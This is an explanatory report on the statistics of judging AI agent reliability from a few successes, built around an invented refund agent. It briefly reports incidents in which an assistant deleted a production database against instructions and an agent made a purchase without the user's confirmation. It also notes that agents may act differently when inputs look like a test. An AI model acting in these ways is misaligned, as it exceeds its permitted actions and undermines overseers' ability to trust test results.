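# Do a few successes on hard cases show that an AI agent is reliable?

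## What a few successes on hard cases are supposed to show

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and changing things outside itself. A refund agent, for example, looks up the order, reads the correspondence, decides whether to give a refund and moves the money, whereas a chatbot that explains the refund policy only produces text. Before an organisation lets an agent work unattended, someone has to judge how often it will go wrong, and the evidence may be little more than a short list of impressive successes. How far such a list supports that judgement is a statistical question about testing, which software engineers were debating well before language models existed.

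Take an invented retailer. Its staff pick ten of the nastiest disputes from their files (contradictory statements, half-delivered orders, a customer who has already reversed the card payment), run a refund agent on each, and find nothing wrong with any of the ten outcomes. Each is a hard-case demonstration: a recorded success on a task that someone chose because it is difficult. In production the same agent would meet 10,000 requests a month, in this mix:

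| Kind of request | Share | Requests a month | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 70% | 7,000 | 0 |
| Large refunds | 20% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Hard disputes | 5% | 500 | 10 |
| Irreversible account closures | 5% | 500 | 0 |

The manager who has to sign off reasons that an agent able to resolve those ten disputes can surely refund a broken mug. People seem to reason this way naturally. In an experiment that *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes, participants watched a robot do one task and rated how far they trusted it with others. After it succeeded at a household task, their trust carried over more fully to household tasks they thought easier. It carried over poorly to different kinds of task. The average gap between trust in the observed task and trust in another was 0.28 within a category of household task and 1.78 across categories. The participants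 were more cautious about unfamiliar work than a manager who approves the agent for account closures because it resolved ten disputes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists a similar inference, from strong benchmark results to a much broader set of untested tasks, as a way practitioners may come to overrate AI, but this is an illustration within a theoretical model, not a measured result.

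### "It can" and "it nearly always does"

Suppose a sceptic at the retailer had said that no AI agent could resolve a hard dispute. One correct resolution would refute that claim. The manager, however, needs a claim about frequency, namely that the agent nearly always gets requests right. A single success is compatible with almost any frequency above zero. An agent that resolves 30% of hard disputes will soon produce a success, and so will one that resolves 99.9% of them. On any one dispute, the second agent is only about three times as likely to succeed as the first.

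Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, read research on agents by the rule that a demonstration of capability does not establish how often the system succeeds. One completed run is good evidence that a task is feasible, but it provides little evidence about rare, bad outcomes. Likewise, one failure does not establish how often a system fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon. That error disproves the claim that the classifier never fails. A user may still be perfectly content if such errors occur once in 10,000 images, but the panda alone doesn't show whether the rate is that low.

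*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success does not establish a capability in that strict sense. Here the word is used in a weaker sense, in which doing a task once is enough to show that an agent can do it.

A gap between the two claims matters in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three failures by systems that internal assessments had rated as capable. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Like the ten disputes, these incidents prove that a seemingly capable system can fail badly,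 but they don't give a failure rate without a count of the runs that went well. The paper's conceptual point is stronger, namely that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work.

### What a claim of reliability has to specify

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. For an agent, it is convenient to express this as the probability of doing the required work without failure, for stated tasks under stated conditions, though most of the effort goes into specifying those tasks and conditions.

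The production distribution is the set of tasks an agent receives in use, together with how often each occurs. The retailer's table is a crude example. Reliability engineers call this distribution the operational profile, and Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined it as the inputs to a program and their relative frequencies. Reliability therefore depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that two users can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure, because one enters the inputs that trigger a fault much more often than the other. A furniture shop with mostly large refunds could install the retailer's agent unchanged and get a different reliability from it.

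There also has to be a failure criterion, a written rule for deciding whether an outcome counts as a failure. It has to cover cases such as the refund agent handing a dispute to a human colleague, the customer giving up halfway, or the right amount arriving a week late. Musa and Ackerman counted any departure from the requirements, including lateness, and then sorted failures by severity. Zhao adds a difficulty specific to agents, which is that an intermediate action or a side effect can be unacceptable even when the final answer looks correct. An agent that settles a dispute properly but also emails the customer's address to the courier's whole mailing list has failed on most criteria. Whoever applies the criterion can also misjudge an outcome, so a recorded success may not be an actual one.

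*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends defining the event, the exposure (how much use the test represents) and the sampling process before any analysis, so that a capability statistic isn't mistaken for evidence of reliability. Nobody at the retailer did this. Its "ten out of ten" means that staff looked at ten outcomes afterwards and had no complaints.

A test is only a sample, so the failure rate it measures (zero, for the refund agent) can differ from the failure rate in use. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the test results do not rule out at a stated confidence level. Bounds in this report are one-sided and at 95% confidence unless otherwise noted. If the true failure rate were higher than such a bound, a result at least as good as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. For ten successes in ten independent trials, the bound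 is about 26%.

Zhao gives a made-up example of using the bound to make a decision. A company will accept a language model for billing disputes only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Testing yields an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should refuse the model, even though the estimate is below the limit. The model may still fail rarely enough, but the tests don't provide enough evidence to show that it does.

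### Two reasons to test

Testers have good reason to use hard cases, which tend to make software fail. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) called this kind of work debug testing and distinguished it from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects to be repaired, concentrating on the inputs most likely to expose them. Operational testing instead runs the software on the same statistical mix of inputs that it will meet in use and records the failures that occur. They held that debug testing yields no technically defensible estimate of the software's resulting reliability.

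Zhao carries the distinction over to language models, under the names debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares it to learning to drive. An instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong. An examiner follows a set protocol, meant to resemble ordinary driving, and decides whether to grant a licence. Nobody would estimate a pupil's accident rate from the lesson on reversing round corners. (Zhao concedes that examination routes are not a representative sample of driving either; the analogy concerns the purpose of the test.)

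The two kinds of testing differ statistically because some faults cause failures far more often in use than others. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults observed would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. For example, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A tester who is good at finding rarely triggered faults could therefore work for months and leave the software about as unreliable as before.

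Musa and Ackerman describe an acceptance test in which supplier and customer agree on an operational profile, draw test runs from it at random, and plot each failure on a chart with regions for accepting, rejecting and continuing. In their example, the target is 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. The first two failures come at 8 and 16 hours, so testing continues. The third comes at 62 hours, and the customer accepts the software. Although this software failed three times and the refund agent never failed, only the software's results support a claim about reliability in use, because the runs came from the agreed profile and the test ran long enough to tell a good failure rate from a bad one.

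Hard cases are still worth testing. Frankl and colleagues compared the two methods by how reliable the software was after repair, and each method did better in some of their models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues for deliberately testing difficult conditions, since random testing may rarely encounter the ones that carry most of the risk. Zhao also allows that one testing campaign can serve both purposes, given careful sampling and a statistical correction for the over-representation of hard cases. The retailer's staff took neither precaution. Their small fault-finding test found no faults, and the manager now wants to treat it as an acceptance test.

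### The argument from hard cases to trust

The manager's reading is reasonable in one respect. If the ten disputes were where the agent was most likely to fail, and it didn't fail there, that should be some evidence that it is reliable. Frankl and colleagues similarly remark that the best rule for when to stop testing may be the one most likely to detect at least one failure, because if such a test finds none, the tester can be most confident that none were missed.

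To see how much, it helps to write the argument out. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, observe that people present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences, resting on assumptions that mostly stay implicit. In the manager's case there are four:

1. The agent's success rate on hard cases really is high.
2. The agent does at least as well on easier cases.
3. The test covers the kinds of task that production brings.
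4. The organisation can afford the failures that remain.

From these the manager concludes that the agent may handle the month's 10,000 requests on its own.

The claim about the success rate extends the argument from ten disputes to hard disputes in general, including the 500 that will arrive next month. This step is purely statistical, and its strength depends on the number of trials and how staff chose them.

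The claim about easier cases, called monotonicity, is that the agent is at least as likely to succeed on an easier task as on a harder one. If it holds, any upper bound on the failure rate for hard disputes also applies to the 7,000 small refunds, even though the retailer has run no trials on them. But the tasks must be ranked by how difficult they are for the agent, and human rankings may not match that. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (February 2026) found that the difficulty of a set of science questions for 22 language models was only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned, though the labels themselves may be inaccurate. Experiments that compare the same systems on easy and hard tasks test monotonicity more directly.

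Coverage is a separate matter, because not all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Closing an account, for example, requires different tools and permissions from settling a dispute. Even if an agent is excellent at weighing evidence about a lost parcel, that doesn't show whether it would close the right account. Monotonicity supports trusting the agent on easier tasks of the same kind, but extending that trust to another kind of task requires a further claim.

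Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. In *New Paper*, an essay accompanying their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unattended, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop being a worry. That range is their judgement, not a measured threshold. At the retailer's volume, it would mean ten failures a month at the lower figure and about one every ten months at the higher. Ten mishandled mugs would cost the retailer very little, but the same failure rate would be much more serious if ten customers irreversibly lost their accounts. The essay also accepts lower reliability for augmentation, where a person checks the output, than for automation, where the agent acts by itself.

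All four premises assume that the agent behaves the same way under test as it does in use. The agent here is more than the underlying model. Zhu and Cai attribute any result to a configured system, made up of the model, the software that manages its tools and memory, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that gives it authority. If the retailer changes the model, its instructions or its permissions between the trial and the launch, the ten successes belong to a different system. Behavior in use can also differ if the trial ran against a copy of the payment system that never timed out, or if the agent acts differently when its inputs look like a test. In a framework that covers language-model services and leaves full agents to further research, Zhao asks for an explanation of why evidence is relevant whenever it comes from simulation, replayed cases or earlier deployment.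 For the refund agent, that means someone at the retailer has to compare the system that resolved the ten disputes with the one about to receive live requests.

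## How much a small number of successes can prove

The manager's first premise is that the agent's success rate on hard disputes is high. Suppose the retailer had tested this more carefully than it did. Its staff drew the ten disputes at random from all the hard ones on file, ran the agent once on each, judged the outcomes by a rule they had written beforehand, and made sure that no trial influenced another. Even then, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%, as a little algebra shows.

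### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the unknown probability that the agent fails on a hard dispute. It succeeds on one dispute with probability 1 − p, on two in a row with probability (1 − p)^2, and on n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided the trials are independent. An agent that fails 20% of the time still has about an 11% chance of getting through ten disputes without a failure, so ten successes hardly rule out a 20% failure rate. At a failure rate of 30%, the chance drops to about 3%. The 95% upper bound lies between the two, at the rate where a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

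(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741 and the bound is 25.9%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted risk of error. At 99% confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

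The last column of this table applies each bound to the 500 hard disputes that the retailer receives in a month.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut 3/n | Failures a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 316 |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 225 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 129 |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 70 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 25 |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 5 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

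The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. The refund agent may well fail on only one hard dispute in a thousand, but ten trials are too few to distinguish it from an agent that fails on one in five.

Further down the table, each tenfold improvement in the bound requires ten times as many trials. *Sample size required for no failures*, a manual page of the Python library reliability, calculates the same 2,995 trials for a batch of LEDs that has to be 99.9% reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wanted accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% for unattended, high-stakes work, and the upper end would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The retailer would need six months of hard disputes to reach even 2,995. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calls for about three billion runs without a failure.

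A clean record also depends on what the testers count as a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for control policies that a supplier has trained by trial and error and delivers as a sealed product. One of the paper's policies steered a simulated car through 10,000 episodes without a task failure, which put an upper bound of 0.04% on its task failure rate. But it exceeded the safety limit in 19.5% of those episodes.

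### The price of a failure

A single failure is enough to fail a zero-failure test. Showing a failure rate below 5% when one trial has failed takes 93 trials instead of 59, and showing a rate below 1% takes 473 instead of 299. The calculation is the same as before, except that the 5% limit now applies to the combined probability of seeing no failures or exactly one.

Allowing one failure makes a test less likely to reject good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the test runs 473 trials and allows one failure, the same agent passes 92% of the time. The extra 174 trials keep the protection against bad agents the same.

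GS and colleagues tabulate how many trials it takes to show that a failure rate is below 5% with 90% confidence, a less strict standard than the 95% used here. It takes 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 with one failure, 105 with two and 306 with ten. Ten failures in 306 trials is an observed rate of 3.3%. With 100 failures, it takes 2,275 trials, an observed rate of 4.4%. The closer an agent's true failure rate is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show which side of the limit it is on.

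### Exact intervals and the usual shortcut

When the record contains both successes and failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the same reasoning to set both a lower and an upper limit on the success rate. For a two-sided 95% interval, the lower limit is the success rate at which the agent would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of doing no better than it did. If the agent never failed and the whole 5% is assigned to the lower limit, the method gives the formula above.

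Evaluators of language models more often use a normal approximation. They compute the standard error of the observed success rate as the square root of (rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of trials, and go 1.96 standard errors up and down from the rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this when n is large, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why it goes wrong in small tests. After ten successes in ten trials, the observed rate is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if the ten disputes had proved the agent perfect. With nine successes out of ten, the interval runs up to 109%.

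The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval. They don't favour the exact interval because it tends to be wider than necessary. For ten clean trials, the one-sided 95% bounds on the failure rate are 21% by Wilson, 24% by a simple Bayesian calculation and 26% by the exact method. These differences are small, but the exact bound may be the better choice for deciding whether to accept an agent. The simulations drew the true success rate at random, so they measure the methods' average performance over good and bad models. The exact method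 keeps its error at or below 5% whatever the true rate is, which is why GS and colleagues chose it. If the true failure rate were 22%, the agent would still produce ten clean trials about 8% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound of 21% would be too low.

### Ten runs on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results of about this size. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would require 20 hours of human work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5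 in 3 of 10.

These results prove that the attack is feasible, but they measure its success rate only roughly. The two-sided 95% exact interval runs from 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs and from 26% to 88% for six. The intervals overlap heavily, but testing the difference directly is a better way to compare the two results. By Fisher's exact test, two versions with the same success rate would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so the difference is nowhere near statistically significant. AISI would have needed about 40 to 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

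Smaller differences take far more runs to establish. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested a cautious rule for certifying which of several recovery actions works best after an agent has failed partway through a task. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs of each action were enough for a verdict 97.9% of the time. When it led by 6 points, even 512 runs of each were enough less than 0.1% of the time.

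The newer version of Mythos Preview may still be better than the older one. The method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models gives a probability of about 90% that the newer version's success rate is higher, though this is a different kind of calculation, which requires an assumption, made before the runs, about the success rates. AISI also had evidence of improvement from a second network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before.

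### Starting from a prior belief

A 95% upper bound of 26% means only that software with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 26%. To assign a probability to the failure rate itself, an assessor must first say how plausible each rate was before the test. This is called the prior, and Bayesian inference updates it with the test results.

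The simplest prior is uniform and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n successes, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, so high rates fade quickly. The chance that the next m tasks all succeed is then the average of (1 − p)^m over the updated beliefs, which works out at

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For the refund agent, the chance that the next dispute goes well is 11/12, or 92%. The chance that the next 100 all go well is 11/111, about 10%. The agent would need 1,899 successes to raise the chance for all 100 to 95%.

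The manager may object that a uniform prior is absurdly gloomy about a commercial product, since it expects failure half the time. Other priors are easy to defend, and each leads somewhere else:

| Belief before the ten trials | Chance that the next 100 tasks all succeed |
|---|---|
| Expects 20% failures, as if one failure and seven successes had already been seen | 2% |
| Every failure rate equally likely | 10% |
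| Expects 1% failures, as if 98 successes had already been seen | 52% |
| Even odds that the agent never fails; otherwise every rate equally likely | 92% |

Every row uses the same ten successes. With so little data, the answer depends mostly on what the assessor already believed. That is legitimate if the belief is supported by evidence, such as records of the same agent doing the same work for another company. But since the ten trials won't contradict a convenient prior belief, someone who wants the agent approved can choose one that gives almost any figure.

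Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing safety-critical software, addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as "there is an even chance that the failure rate is 1% or less", and leaves the rest of the prior open. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to find the prior that gives the lowest chance of future success while still fitting those beliefs. If that lowest chance is acceptable, the software is acceptable under every prior that fits them.

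With that one stated belief, their method gives the refund agent a worst-case chance of 22% of succeeding on all of the next 100 disputes. The optimist in the last row of the table also gives about even odds to a failure rate of 1% or less, but reached 92% by assuming, without stating it, that an agent in that range never fails. The worst-case prior assumes that such an agent fails exactly 1% of the time. Because of that assumption, three hundred further successes would raise the worst case only to 34%, and no number could raise it above 37%, which is the chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets through 100 tasks. To do better, the assessor has to justify a belief about lower failure rates. If the assessor states no belief, the worst case is zero, however long the clean record.

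Salako and Muhammad stress that such conservatism is relative, because a prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. The stated beliefs may also be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also assume that trials are independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions considerably.

### Selection, silence and stopping

So far we have assumed that the ten disputes were the only trials. Suppose instead that the staff ran the agent on 20 disputes and reported only the ten that went well. An agent that fails half the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in at least ten of 20 disputes. The full record of ten successes and ten failures gives an upper bound of 70% on the failure rate, but a reader who saw only the ten successes would calculate a bound of 26%.

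A clean record can mislead even when nobody has deleted any failures. A supplier may try ten versions of its instructions to the agent, test each on ten disputes, and show the customer the version that got all ten right. If every version fails 20% of the time, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of them produces a clean record. Each test may have been run properly, but the formula for the bound applies to a single batch of trials, and the customer is seeing the best of ten batches. Correcting for the number of versions would fix this, but it is simpler to test the winning version again on new disputes.

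*READY or Not* (2026) builds this precaution into its test of whether agents are ready for deployment. The procedure uses a score to decide which cases the agent may handle and which go to human review. It sets the cut-off on one group of cases, freezes it, and only then computes an exact one-sided 95% bound from a separate group of 375. If the testers had chosen the cut-off using those 375 cases, the bound would have made the agent look more reliable than it was.

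A tester who has seen no failures can stop at any time and use the upper bound on the failure rate for the number of trials completed. That bound will be wrong only if the agent passes enough trials in a row to bring it below the true failure rate, which has a probability of at most 5%. The results can become misleading if the tester continues after a failure or restarts the count. For example, an agent that fails 30% of the time will take about 115 trials on average to produce ten successes in a row, and a tester who reports only those ten leaves out every failure.

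*CORE-RL* comes close to inviting this mistake because it suggests enlarging a test step by step, as long as the preliminary results leave certification feasible, but its sample sizes hold only for tests whose size was fixed in advance. Suppose a tester uses those sizes as checkpoints and accepts the agent after 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time is supposed to pass at most 10% of the time, but with three chances it passes almost 18% of the time.

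Testers can decide when to stop as results come in if their method accounts for repeated looks at those results. The acceptance chart that Musa and Ackerman described has boundaries that account for these looks from the start, so testers can make a decision after each failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops. This bound is wider than the ordinary one, but the number of trials required grows in the same way for both as the target becomes stricter.

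### Fifty trials that are worth fifteen

A retailer with only ten hard disputes might run the agent five times on each. If all 50 trials succeed, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. But trials on the same dispute tend to turn out alike. An agent that has resolved the half-delivered order correctly once will probably do so again, so a fifth run on it adds less information than a run on a new dispute would.

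Statisticians measure this likeness by the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task gives the same result. With m runs of each task, the effective sample size is

total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 50 runs count as about 15 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5.8% to about 18%. More repetition adds little, because the ten disputes can never count as more than 10/0.6, or about 17, independent trials. Running the ten disputes and seven new ones once each would provide about as much evidence as repeating the original ten indefinitely.

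A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured values between 0.30 and 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Over that range, the 50 runs would be equivalent to 12 to 23 independent runs. If all 50 runs succeed, the retailer can't measure the correlation from its own test because the results don't vary, so it has to get the figure from elsewhere. The formula also describes the precision of an average, so using it in the zero-failure bound is only a rule of thumb.

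Different tasks can be alike too. If ten disputes involve deliveries by the same courier, an agent may succeed on all of them or fail on all of them, much as a reader may with test questions about one passage. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with such clusters. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

AISI's ten attempts are an extreme case because they are all runs of one task. The interval from 26% to 88% describes how often that version of Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones under those test conditions. The ten attempts cover only one network, so they are a sample of one for estimating how often it would complete an attack on other networks of the same kind.

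### Clean records on separate steps

Whole tasks can be long and expensive, so testers may test an agent one step at a time. They divide the task into milestones, place the agent in a prepared state at the start of each, and let it try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests imply for the whole task. It examines records that consist entirely of failures, because they come from tests for dangerous capabilities, where the developer hopes that the agent cannot do the task. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones.

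Suppose each milestone has the same probability of success. At the 97.5% confidence that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, forty failures rule out a probability above 8.8%. The probability of passing all four milestones in an uninterrupted run is then at most 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. In use, though, the agent may get many attempts, and the risk depends on what it loses when an attempt fails.

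If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts, each a single try at one milestone, a run of four successes can start at B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. That stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the guarantee to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the guarantee holds for only 10 attempts. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 recorded failures if the agent starts over after each failure, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

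The retailer, by contrast, wants the agent to complete the task. Suppose a refund has four steps (find the order, read the correspondence, decide, pay) and the agent has passed ten separate tests of each. Suppose also that a single failed step spoils the refund for good, because the money has gone to the wrong account. The forty successes then put the same upper bound on the refund's probability of failure as ten successful refunds from start to finish would, which is again 26%. A refund succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the four steps' probabilities. The probability of passing all forty step tests is that product raised to the tenth power, which is also the probability that ten refunds all succeed.

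If the agent can detect a failed refund, undo it and retry once, the customer loses out only when both attempts fail. The bound then falls to 26% of 26%, or about 6.7%. The same ability to recover from a failure makes the dangerous agent more of a threat.

That calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a similar condition, that nothing in the history of an attempt raises the probability of success above the figure for the tests. They show that if some circumstance the tester can't see makes an agent pass either both of two milestones or neither, the chance of completing the task equals the chance of passing one milestone, not its square. In the retailer's case, an ambiguous order record that misleads the agent once may well mislead it again, and then the bound goes back up towards 26%.

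The step tests also don't show that the prepared states resemble the ones an agent reaches on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say their method does not test it. They cite a study in which estimates from milestones could understate how often agents completed the whole task. For the refund agent, the estimate could easily be too high instead, because a tester who supplies the correct order before each test of the payment step never sees what the agent pays after looking up the wrong one.

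## From hard test cases to the full mix of production work

Hard disputes make up only 5% of the refund agent's work. However many of them it resolves, the manager still has to get from that 5% to the 10,000 requests of an ordinary month. Reliability engineers do this with a weighted average. They divide the production distribution into strata, which are groups of tasks that they sample and judge separately, and multiply each stratum's failure rate by its share of the work:

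p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

Each w is a stratum's share of production, each p is the failure rate within that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. For the retailer, the overall failure rate is 0.70 times the rate for small refunds, plus 0.20 times the rate for large refunds, plus 0.05 times the rate for hard disputes, plus 0.05 times the rate for account closures. The ten trials provide direct evidence only about the rate for hard disputes.

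### The same model in different jobs

The shares can matter as much as the failure rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present a method called HIP-LLM, which combines a model's test results with an assumed mix of tasks. One of their examples uses two reading tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. They then varied the share of RACE-H questions in the assumed workload. Weighting the published scores by the shares they chose gives these success rates:

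| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models seem to fail about equally often when most questions are yes/no, but GPT-4o fails almost three times as often as the other model when most are from RACE-H. HIP-LLM defines reliability over a series of tasks, which widens the gap further. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o's chance of getting all ten of the next tasks right is about 26% with mostly yes/no questions and 0.5% with mostly RACE-H questions.

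The example illustrates the method but is poor evidence about the models, which newer ones have replaced. The mixes were invented, as Zhao also points out. The 55.2% figure is doubtful too, because the paper's discussion of RACE-H ranks GPT-4o above two models that score over 80% in the paper's results table. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools.

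### What monotonicity contributes

The retailer knows what share of its work each type of task makes up, but it has a bound for only one of the four failure rates. If the manager assumes nothing about the other three, each could be 100%, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 100%, or about 96%. If the manager assumes monotonicity, meaning that the agent does at least as well on easier tasks, the 26% bound applies to the other three rates too, and so to the overall rate.

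| Assumption about the other 95% of the work | Bound after 10 clean disputes | Bound after 299 clean disputes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Refunds are no harder than disputes; closures could always fail | 30% | 6% |
| Nothing is harder than a dispute | 26% | 1% |

The inference therefore depends almost entirely on monotonicity. Without that assumption, 289 further successes on disputes lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate by about one percentage point. Even if the assumption holds, ten successes are still consistent with almost 2,600 failures a month.

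The manager could have reached the same 26% without assuming monotonicity if the agent had completed ten requests drawn at random from the whole month's work, because the formula for a clean record would have applied directly to the overall failure rate. With monotonicity, the hard disputes are only as informative as a random sample, because the assumption still allows the agent to fail as often on small refunds as on disputes. To learn more from hard cases than from random ones, the manager has to know how much easier the other work is.

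Engineers who rely on monotonicity state it as an assumption. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) ranks the states a system can be in. It assumes that if one state ranks at least as high as another, the system is at least as likely to stay safe when it starts from the first. The paper offers a cautious, intuitive argument that a state with a larger safety margin "may have a higher chance of remaining safe".

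The same definition works for an agent, with tasks in place of states, but the difficulty ranking must not depend on the agent's own results. If "harder" means "this agent fails on it more often", monotonicity is true by definition. It is also useless, because ranking small refunds below disputes would require testing the agent on small refunds, which the manager hoped to avoid. If the ranking has an independent basis, such as the length of the case file, experiments can refute monotonicity.

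### Proof loads

The best argument for testing on hard tasks comes from structural engineering. In a proof-load test, engineers put a load well above normal traffic on a bridge and see whether it holds. Monotonicity follows from physics, since a span that carries 60 tonnes at its midpoint can also carry 40 tonnes there. The span's strength is also practically fixed on the day of the test, so one success rules out failure at every lighter load in the same position. Engineers don't need ten successes, and they aren't left with a possible failure rate of 26%.

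Engineers worked out in the 1980s how surviving a proof load test affects a bridge's reliability, as de Vries (2026) recounts in *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*. Before the test, they describe the bridge's unknown strength with a probability distribution. If the bridge survives, they cut off the part of the distribution below the test load, which leaves only the risk from heavier loads. The test load therefore has to exceed the loads the bridge will normally carry. An American manual sets the default test load at 1.4 times the load in its standard traffic model.

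Even so, de Vries concludes that engineers should not rely on proof loading alone to assess reliability. Concrete deteriorates and traffic grows heavier, so a past test becomes weaker evidence over time. A bridge also has many spans and cross-sections and can fail in more than one way, and a few load tests rarely cover them all. If engineers test only some of the spans, they need a heavier load to compensate, and de Vries calculates how much heavier. In case studies, engineers could use test loads up to 25% lower when they also had laboratory data and measurements of how the bridge behaved under the load, instead of knowing only that it survived.

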